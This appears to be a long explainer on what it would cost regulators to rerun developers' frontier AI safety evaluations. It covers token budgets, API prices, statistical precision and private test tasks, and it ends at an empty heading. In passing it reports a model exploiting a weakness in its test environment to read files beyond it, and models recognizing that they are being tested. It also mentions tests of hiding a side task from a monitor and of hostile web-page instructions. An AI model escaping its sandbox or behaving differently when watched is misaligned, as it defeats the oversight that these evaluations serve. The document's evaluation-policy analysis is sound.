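# What It Would Cost Regulators to Reproduce Frontier AI Evaluations

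## What rerunning a developer's safety tests involves

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, run evaluations on each new one before they release it. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations assess how well the model writes software or answers medical questions, and others assess whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. At release, the developer reports the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages.

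Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in that card itself. People want an outside check because the developer chooses, runs and reports the tests on which its own release depends. One option is reproduction, in which an outside body runs the developer's evaluation again on the same model, independently of the developer. A more limited option is reanalysis, in which the outside body checks the developer's stored outputs and scores without running the model again. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put verifying companies' claims first among the benefits of outside testing, though it thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a model as safe.

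The simplest evaluation is a set of questions. The model answers each one, and a program, a human expert or a second model checks the answer against a key or grading guide. Developers charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, which is often a piece of a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Many safety tests instead use an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or browser. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

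A score therefore depends on the whole test set-up, and even small changes can matter. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology question set to suit the reasoning settings of newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic does not think the differences are meaningful, and it may well be right, but a regulator who reran "the virology test" without knowing which version the developer had used could rank the two models in the opposite order from the developer.

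### The tests in one system card

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The table gives a rough count of the tests in their shared card, estimated from the card's headings and text. Each named test counts once, however many languages or conditions it has. The count excludes reviews of training data and of everyday use. Other counting rules could easily give 80 or 120.

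| Kind of test | Number (estimate) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 9 | Experts probing the model for help with weapons; virology questions; design of RNA sequences |
| AI research | 4 | Finding the causes of past engineering faults; a contest in training a small model quickly |
| Hacking ability | 4 | Writing attacks on known flaws in Chrome, Firefox and Linux |
| Safeguards against hacking misuse | 7 | Automated attackers that try to get past the filters |
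| Harmful requests, mental health, bias | 9 | Requests that break the usage policy; conversations about self-harm |
| Misuse and hijacking of agents | 7 | Malicious coding requests; hostile instructions hidden in a web page |
| Honesty and alignment | 11 | Stating known falsehoods under pressure; hiding a side task from a monitor |
| Model welfare | 7 | Interviews with the model about its circumstances |
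| General ability | 37 | Software, mathematics, law, medicine |

That makes about 95 tests, of which about 50 concern danger or safety (everything above the last two rows). All the tests together produce many more separate results, probably several hundred. The test of harmful requests alone covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. Another test, in which the model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble, has five conditions with eight attempts at each, or 40 runs for each model compared. The card reports only part of what Anthropic measures. The company gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores on 212 benchmarks.

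Some of these tests are much easier for an outsider to repeat than others. Anyone with the model and the questions can rerun a question set. For one biology exercise, by contrast, five biologists with doctorates worked for 16 hours alongside specialists in using language models, and independent experts graded the plans they wrote. One of the AI research tests places the model inside a snapshot of Anthropic's own code, logs and staff messages, so nobody can rerun it without those records. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, it gave the most weight to its own staff's daily experience of working with the model, which a regulator could ask about in interviews but could not rerun.

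Other recent cards have much the same contents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on attempts to defeat safeguards, on deception, and on how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups its tests of dangerous abilities under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has released a newer model since September, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through that model's card under nearly the same section headings and numbers.

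### Four depths of checking

An outside body can check a result by reading the developer's logs, rescoring the stored outputs, rerunning the test, or building its own test. For any given test, the cost rises in that order. ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests, shows what each more expensive method adds.

ExploitGym is a public benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and collaborators, including staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It contains 869 real software flaws: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and 186 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the bug, and must turn the bug into a working attack that reads a secret it isn't permitted to access. Agents sometimes succeed through a different flaw, so a judge model checks whether each success used the intended one. Anthropic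 reported the number of confirmed successes under two-hour and six-hour limits, and found that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5.

**Reading the logs.** Logs record what the agent did at each step, so a reader could recount the successes and pick out tasks that failed only because the test machine crashed or the agent declined to try. A reader might also catch an agent that reached the secret by a route outside the task. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, for example, a partner of Anthropic saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment and read files beyond it. Logs can also clear up vague reporting. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording and incomplete results in Anthropic's November card obscure how often the newer Mythos 5.2 recognized that it was in a test. Someone with the full logs could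 probably work that out.

The weakness of log reading is that the developer supplies the logs. Suppose a company ran ExploitGym three times and handed over only the run with the lowest score. Every number would add up. (People usually worry that companies will publish their best runs. With a test of dangerous ability, the temptation is to publish the worst.)

**Rescoring the outputs** means keeping the developer's stored outputs but replacing the scoring. ExploitGym is a good candidate because, in Anthropic's runs, the judge was always the same model as the one under test. Expert audits of past attempts support the judging method in general, but they are less reassuring in that case. A regulator could use a different judge, or pay security experts to review a sample. It could also change what counts as a success. Anthropic's figure gives no credit when an agent breaks in through an unintended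 flaw, which makes sense for measuring whether the agent solved the task as set. But such a break-in surely counts towards how dangerous the model is, and a second tally that included it would cost very little.

Rescoring would also help with other tests in the card. In one, the model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies, and Anthropic concedes that the automatic scoring may reject workable designs and pass some that would never yield a functioning virus. But stored outputs contain only what the model did under the developer's set-up. If a clumsy scaffold or a short time limit held the model back, the score will stay too low even with better grading.

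To rerun the test, the checker uses the same model, the same 869 tasks, the same scaffold and the same time limits. This exposes a lucky or unlucky run, a faulty installation and, in the extreme case, an invented result. It also deals with selective reporting. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders with stable access to one fixed version of a model can replicate runs, and that developers then cannot choose which runs the public hears about.

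Rerunning the tests requires the same model the developer tested, which ordinary access may not provide. Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. The public version, Fable 5.1, passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its filters reacted consistently throughout the hacking tests. A regulator who bought ordinary access and reran ExploitGym would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8. The model's speed also matters, because the tests' time limits count hours on the clock. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 in a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly, and an agent in that mode could presumably get much more done in two hours than at normal speed.

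Even a perfect rerun repeats every flaw in the test's design. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks a test for dangerous abilities into four steps: list the ways a model could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act on the result. A rerun repeats only the third step. If the designers overlooked a route to harm, or if a model can fail the stand-in task but still cause the real harm, the rerun will give the same misleading result as the original. ExploitGym gives the agent a known bug, so it reveals little about whether the agent could find its own way through a company's network. The bugs also come largely from public records, and a model may have read about some of them in training, which would inflate the score equally in both runs.

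**Building new tests.** A body that writes its own tasks can avoid these problems, provided it also does its own elicitation, which means finding the set-up in which a model performs best. Even slight changes to the set-up can affect scores. On ExploitBench, a related test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 of 16 milestones. When the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61.

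AISI has built its own hacking tests, including a simulated network called Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs with safeguards off, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The clearest case of a new test changing a release comes from biology. The nonprofit SecureBio had early access to the same model and tested it with its own requests for help in evading DNA screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) recounts that an early variant without the outer layer of filters rarely refused. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every time. Variants with the full production safeguards had always refused, so the public would not have met the weakness directly, but SecureBio had found that one of the model's two lines of defense was weak.

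A new test can't show whether the developer's ExploitGym score was right. If AISI finds a model more dangerous than its maker did, the maker may have made a mistake, or the two may have measured different things. Outside testers therefore tend to combine methods. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on Anthropic's own scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR added three tests of its choosing over ten business days. The assessment describes no rerun of Anthropic's tests, and METR did not set out to verify whether the model stayed under the company's risk thresholds. A few new tests like these may well cost less than rerunning all 50 or so safety tests in the card.

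### The parts of the cost

Whatever the depth, the bill has the same four parts:

**total cost = computing + test material + staff time + secure access**

Computing costs cover the model's tokens and the machines on which agents work. Test material includes the tasks, the grading guides and any results from people who attempted the same tasks. Staff time includes running the tests, elicitation and interpretation. Secure access covers the measures needed to let outsiders use an unreleased or unguarded model without leaks. Charnock and colleagues mention controlled interfaces, audit trails, confidentiality agreements and personnel screening. The developer bears part of the cost of secure access because its employees have to set it up and supervise it. Reading logs requires staff time and secure access but almost no computing. Rescoring adds a little computing for the judge, rerunning adds the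 full computing bill, and new tests add the cost of writing the material.

Some of these costs arise once and others recur with each model. If a test costs *B* to build and *R* to run, and remains informative for *n* models, then its cost per model is *R* + *B*/*n*. A regulator can avoid most of *B* by using a public benchmark such as ExploitGym, which can also be used on more than one company's models. OpenAI, for example, used ExploitGym problems in a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would take forbidden bait. But Anthropic developed its Firefox test with Mozilla, the browser's maker, and an outsider would have to obtain the material from them or write an equivalent.

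A test seems to stay useful for only a few models. Anthropic has dropped the hacking benchmark CyberGym from its system cards because scores had reached the ceiling. It also skipped its older automated AI research tasks for Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. A model has already succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy, so that test can hardly show further improvement. A regulator will therefore need to budget for building tests more than once.

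Elapsed time is a separate limit, and a larger budget only partly relaxes it. If an agent made one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks and used the full six hours every time, running the attempts one after another would take 5,214 hours, or about 217 days. Running 100 agents in parallel would take a little over two days, if the developer allowed that much simultaneous use. Extra money shortens trials with human participants far less. AISI estimates a few days for automated tests and several weeks for its most intensive tier, which can include such trials. A larger budget pays for more participants at once, but each still needs the same hours for the task, and the analysis cannot start until they finish.

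## The computing cost of running the tests

For most tests, the computing bill comes from one multiplication:

**computing cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token**

If the test requires the model to train other models, the tester must also rent processors for the training. Testers usually give the model several attempts at each task, because a model that fails once may succeed the next time.

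Testers can easily underestimate how many tokens an attempt uses. At each step, the agent's scaffold sends the model the whole record so far, so the tester pays for the early part of that record many times. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on the finances of construction firms, 200 attempts used about 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens.

The machines on which agents work cost much less than the tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the company's price list for November 2026, lists a small virtual machine with 4 gigabytes of memory at $0.12 for 20 minutes. At that rate, the machines would cost about $1,900 (estimate) if an agent used the full six hours on each of ExploitGym's 869 hacking tasks. The tokens could easily cost fifty times as much, so the estimates below exclude the machines.

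### What test runs have cost

The fullest public accounts of these costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under common conditions. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They made 21,730 attempts for about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, or a little under $2 an attempt. They ran each combination of model and scaffold only once per benchmark. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that a version with enough repeats to measure reliability would cost eight times as much, or about $320,000.

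A regulator checking a single model would need only a fraction of that. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) lists the cost of a run on seven of the nine benchmarks. Across those seven, the median runs add up to about $800 and the most expensive runs to about $7,600. Doing the most expensive runs eight times each would cost roughly $61,000 (estimate). That figure probably overstates the cost for any one model, because different set-ups were the most expensive on different benchmarks.

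Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, one set-up cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6%. A regulator who reruns a test with its own scaffold could therefore pay more than the developer and get a lower score.

Tests of AI research ability cost more per task, because the agent has to train models or run other people's experiments. Three of them are well known:

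- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven research engineering problems. Each allows eight hours on one to six H100s, Nvidia processors made for AI work.
- MLE-Bench, from OpenAI, has 75 data science contests. Each takes 24 hours on an A10, a smaller processor.
- PaperBench, also from OpenAI, asks an agent to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. A judge model then grades the work against 8,316 criteria.

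The table gives their costs alongside those of some cheaper tests.

| Test | What one run covers | Cost | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 problems, 56 to 336 processor hours | $140 to $840, without tokens | April 2026 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 contests, 1,800 processor hours | About $5,500 with OpenAI's o1-preview | April 2026 |
| PaperBench | 20 papers | About $9,500 with OpenAI's o1 | April 2026 |
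| CFAgentBench | 40 tasks, 5 attempts each | About $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 |
| CRM-Agent-Bench | 555 tasks in customer-records software | $191 with Claude Opus 5, $107 with GPT-5.6 Sol, $16 with Gemini 3.8 Flash | October 2026 |

The figures for the three research tests are Hugging Face's calculations, and those for MLE-Bench and PaperBench are based on old models. On MLE-Bench, OpenAI's o1-preview used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which cost about $2,800. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same tokens would cost $1,620. Renting the processors would still cost an estimated $2,700, assuming unchanged rental prices and no discounts.

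Grading can also be a large expense. Grading PaperBench costs $1,320 with o3-mini as the judge. With o1, it would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, twice the cost of the agent's tokens.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) gives some of the most recent prices, and they vary widely between models of similar ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the three models in the table, also had the highest score. But a regulator can't choose a cheaper model, because it has to test the one the developer is about to release.

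The price per token does not determine how much a model will cost to test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both had list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, found in September that Astra matched Fable's score on the company's main index at about 40% of the cost per task. Most of that gap presumably comes from Astra using fewer tokens. A regulator should therefore run a small pilot before committing to a budget.

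### How many tokens a fair test needs

Testers normally set a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt. A small budget saves money but can cut off an attempt that would have succeeded.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI studied this effect on its own hacking tasks, in which the agent must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. It raised the budget to 50 million tokens. For about 8% of the tasks, the agents succeeded only after the budget passed 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings, so the tester pays up to 20 times as much for about four equal increases in the success rate.

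AISI's follow-up paper, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. A regulator using the smaller budget would therefore have understated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

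The 14-hour figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the data. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person only 12 hours. AISI also found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest of these tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. For models that strong, a bigger token budget on the same tasks would reveal little, and the money would be better spent on longer tasks.

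One such task is The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

In general, the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a person would need. AISI fitted the relationship as a power law:

**tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0**

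With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which rises much faster than the fitted exponent. The Last Ones needed at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take 60 million tokens, far short of billions. The fitted exponent is based on data, so it is probably the safer guide, but a regulator planning tests of week-long tasks should expect its first estimate to be badly wrong.

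Larger computing budgets do not help on every kind of test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind much of AISI's work, compared the budgets testers usually allow with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
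| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. A regulator could therefore use ordinary token budgets for sets of medical questions and large ones for hacking and mathematics.

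*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) supports the general pattern. Four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, though the gains shrank towards the top of that range. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons, which seems to conflict with this pattern. But they changed how much the model reasoned, whereas AISI lengthened the whole attempt. They also used models from 2025 or earlier, and AISI found that older models gained less from large budgets.

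If a regulator reruns a test with a smaller token budget than the developer used, it will get a lower score and may wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated the danger. If both use a small budget, their scores will agree but both will be too low. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it past a danger threshold.

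A regulator also has to know the developer's token budget to match it. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on benchmark set-ups, including system cards, papers and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

A tester with a fixed number of tokens must also decide whether to make one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The short attempts raised the score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 on software repair and mathematics. On the mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with short attempts. For agents, then, it usually makes sense to give each attempt enough tokens before adding more attempts.

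### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to rerun a set of hacking tasks about the size of AISI's. AISI's study of task length used 78 of them. The regulator makes ten attempts at each, as AISI did in its March study, with a budget of 50 million tokens:

78 tasks × 10 attempts × 50 million tokens = 39 billion tokens

This costs $39,000 at an average price of $1 per million tokens and $195,000 at $5 per million. To find out which estimate is more realistic, the regulator has to separate three kinds of token, because their prices differ by a factor of up to 200.

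A developer can keep the record an agent sends in temporary storage, called a cache, and charge much less to read it when the agent sends it again. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens of cached input. New input costs $8 per million, or $10 if OpenAI stores it for the next step, and output costs $40. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2 are also $8 for new input and $40 for output, but cached input is $0.20.

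No published source gives the split for long hacking attempts, so the table includes several possibilities. All its figures are estimates at Astra's prices. They assume that every attempt uses its full budget and that an unreleased model costs the same as it will after release.

| Cached input | New input | Output | Average price per million tokens | All 780 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 1% | $1.18 | $46,000 |
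| 90% | 7% | 3% | $2.26 | $88,000 |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | $5.32 | $207,000 |
| None | 97% | 3% | $8.96 | $349,000 |

The 3% output share comes from CFAgentBench. The 10% share is close to what o1-preview produced on MLE-Bench, so it is also plausible for a model that reasons at length. With a 3% output share and caching, testing Fable 5.2 would cost about $81,000 if Anthropic charges the same 25% premium for storing input as it did for Mythos 5.1.

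AISI's spending suggests that the real bill would be lower. Its attempts, each with a budget of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 each, 780 attempts would cost $7,800. The average is presumably so low because many attempts ended early, when the agent found the answer. An attempt that used its whole budget cost less than $1.20 per million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also list a low cost for The Last Ones, about $80 a run with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. But AISI was testing earlier models at earlier prices. For a late-2026 model, $10,000 to $90,000 seems a reasonable estimate for the whole set of 78 tasks.

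By the same method, one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use about 43 billion tokens and cost about $98,000 at $2.26 per million (estimate). Anthropic limited its attempts by time, not tokens, so the true figures could be quite different.

A few details of the price lists could change these totals. If the cache expires while an agent is waiting for a slow program, the tester must pay to store the whole record again. OpenAI offers storage for 30 minutes or, at twice the price, 12 hours. Both companies charge 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region, which a government might well require. OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security users, at $20 for input and $100 for output. With 3% output and the cache in use, the 780 attempts would cost about $255,000 on that model (estimate).

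Discounts for slow processing are of little use for tests of agents. Anthropic halves its prices for requests submitted in a batch, and OpenAI takes 30% off if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours. These discounts work well for a set of separate questions, but an agent cannot start a step until it has the result of the previous one. An attempt with 300 steps could take 25 days if each step waited two hours.

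### How precise the score would be

The number of tasks and attempts also determines how much a score means. If a model solves half of *n* tasks, with one attempt at each, the 95% margin of error is:

**margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)**

With 78 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true success rate from 39% to 61%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 384 tasks, nearly five times as many.

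More attempts at the same tasks help less than one might expect. Some of the uncertainty comes from luck within each attempt, and repeats average it out. The rest comes from the choice of tasks: another 78 hacking tasks might have been easier or harder, and no number of repeats can correct for that. If *k* is the number of attempts per task, the two parts add up like this:

**variance of the score = (variation between tasks)/n + (luck within attempts)/(n × k)**

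A regulator who reruns a developer's test has an advantage, because it only needs to know whether the developer's score on these particular tasks was right, not how the model would do on all possible hacking tasks. Both runs use the same tasks, which statisticians call a paired comparison, so the difficulty of the tasks affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

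The table shows the estimated size of the advantage for 78 tasks. The estimates assume that the model's chances of solving the tasks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that the developer and the regulator make the same number of attempts.

| 95% margin of error, in percentage points | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| A single score | 11 | 7 |
| Difference between two runs on different tasks | 16 | 10 |
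| Difference between two runs on the same tasks | 13 | 4 |

With ten attempts on the same tasks, the regulator could detect a discrepancy of about 4 points, but with different tasks it would miss anything much below 10 points. In practice, a model often succeeds every time or fails every time on many tasks, which would let the regulator detect even smaller discrepancies when it uses the same tasks.

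The regulator cannot get all of this precision by itself. If the developer made only one attempt per task, the margin would be about 9.5 points even if the regulator made ten. To calculate the margin properly, the regulator also needs the developer's result on every task, and system cards usually give only the total. A larger set of tasks reduces the margin. If each side made one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, the margin would be about 4 points on the same assumptions.

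Even AISI had to settle for samples in its March study that it describes as large enough to show that bigger budgets help, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely.

### Falling prices and growing tests

AI is getting cheaper quickly, which might suggest that a regulator could wait until the tests cost less to run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The estimate depends heavily on what is measured. Cottier (2025) gave a range from 9-fold to 900-fold in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*.

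But this is the price of a fixed level of ability, and a regulator has to test the newest models. In September 2025 the most expensive model on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now each cost $8 for input and $40 for output. Token prices for leading models have fallen by a little under half in 14 months, though not steadily. GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026 at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

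Meanwhile, the tests have come to use more tokens. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1, which introduced long reasoning, used eight times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the same seven benchmarks and cost $2,767 to test, compared with $109 for GPT-4o. Since then, AISI has gone from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million, and to more than 100 million for the latest models. On MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens. At $2.26 per million tokens, a single attempt of that size would cost about $2,300 (estimate).

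AISI found that time horizons on its hacking tasks, measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, doubled every 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. If testers lengthen their tasks to keep up, the power law implies that each attempt will need 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens a year later. If the price of a token roughly halves each year, the cost of testing a leading model will still grow, by a rough estimate, two- or threefold a year. Growth could be faster, because AISI's trend was about 60% steeper when it measured horizons with 50 million tokens. It could also be slower, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than their predecessors.

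The fall in prices is also a reason to run the expensive tests. Cottier argues that these tests give early warning, because an ability that is expensive to bring out today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use. He thought thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year. A budget of 50 million tokens costs 20 times as much as one of 2.5 million. If prices fall 13-fold a year, then in about 14 months a result that needs the large budget today will cost what the small budget costs now. This estimate assumes that hacking ability gets cheaper as fast as benchmark scores do. A regulator who tests only with the small budget therefore misses what people spending that amount will probably be able to do next year.

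### Shortening the tests

Running fewer tasks also saves money, and it works very well for sets of questions. Hugging Face describes studies of HELM, a large collection of language tests from Stanford, in which researchers cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. tinyBenchmarks reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%.

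Question sets are already the cheap part of testing. If a model writes 10,000 tokens in answer to each of 1,000 questions, the output costs an estimated $400 at $40 per million tokens, or half that with Anthropic's batch discount. Shortening such a test a hundredfold would save less than $400, and a single attempt at a long hacking task might often cost more than that.

Agent tests can be shortened much less. Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, on the theory that very easy and very hard tasks do little to distinguish agents. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test about two to three times cheaper. Hugging Face puts the range at 2 to 3.5 times. No general method exists for shortening tests that require the agent to train models.

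Ndzomga's shortened tests preserved the ranking of agents well but predicted their scores much less reliably, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. He advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability. Safety regulators usually need to make such claims, because they need to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task rather than how it ranks. The method also discards the hardest tasks, and a new model's first success on one of those may be the most important result of the whole test. The method might still help a regulator decide quickly whether a new model is clearly stronger than the last one and deserves a full test.

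A random sample of the tasks is better for checking a developer's score. The regulator compares its results with the developer's on the sampled tasks only, so it doesn't matter much whether they are typical of the rest. Rerunning 39 of the 78 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, would halve the cost and widen the margin from about 4 points to about 6 (an estimate, on the same assumptions as before). The regulator should choose the sample after the developer hands over its results, so that the developer cannot know in advance which tasks will be checked.

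## Test tasks, human comparison groups and secure test environments

The computing bill does not cover developing the test tasks, finding a way to interpret the scores, or setting up a safe place to run a model with its safeguards off. Each of these can cost more than the computing, but a regulator can pay for most of them once and use them on several models.

### Private tasks

A private task is one that a model can't have seen in training, because neither the problem nor its solution has appeared online. Developers train models on web text, so a model may remember the answer to a public task instead of working it out. METR sorts the tasks in HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, into four grades, from tasks that only METR has seen to tasks whose published solutions look easy to memorize. An outside contributor doubts that METR can know these grades, in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR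 paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. METR lists the contributor's own task as fully private, but it would have had no way to know if the contributor had reused the idea elsewhere.

Private tasks are scarce. When the contributor kept only the fully private HCAST tasks, 32 of the 170 tasks in METR's study remained. A study author replied that having fewer tasks would by itself widen the margins of error by a factor of about √(170/32), or 2.3. The author would have liked 170 good private tasks, but METR didn't have time to make them.

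Public tests also contain mistakes that a regulator would have to find and fix. According to a Hugging Face article, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the tasks on one public test of airline customer service. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. The same article describes a review of 17 agent benchmarks, in which seven withheld no tasks from the public and five others withheld the wrong kind.

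Nonprofits, government institutes and specialist companies write most of the private tasks. METR pays outsiders bounties for tasks. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI presents a test it worked on with SecureBio, which measures whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from partial descriptions. AI models can't yet take over much of this work. METR recently asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

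METR (2026) estimates the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more widely.

Long agent tasks cost more apiece. Someone has to write the task, set up the machines and files, write the scoring program, and then solve the task to prove it can be done. For a task that takes a skilled person a week, 40 hours of writing and 40 hours of solving would cost $8,000, and a set of 30 would cost $240,000. These estimates, like all labor cost estimates in this section, use $100 an hour as a round figure for skilled technical work. A task that needs a simulated company network would take far longer to build.

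Hacking tests can require serious flaws that nobody has published, which staff cannot reliably find however long they work. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit such flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that he would have to buy them on the exploit market, where the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million (estimate), several times as much as running all of ExploitGym once.

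A flaw bought this way can suddenly lose its value as a test, because once the software's maker discovers and patches it, descriptions of it start to appear online and the task is no better than a public one. A regulator that keeps a flaw secret to protect its test also leaves the software's users exposed. Some governments could perhaps borrow flaws from their own intelligence agencies, but that would save only the purchase price and leave both of these problems in place.

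Even a task that stays secret becomes too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its newly expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already solved almost everything in it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. A set of tasks ranging from one week to one month of human work covers about two doublings, so at that rate it would go from very hard to nearly saturated in roughly seven months (estimate).

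### Human baselines

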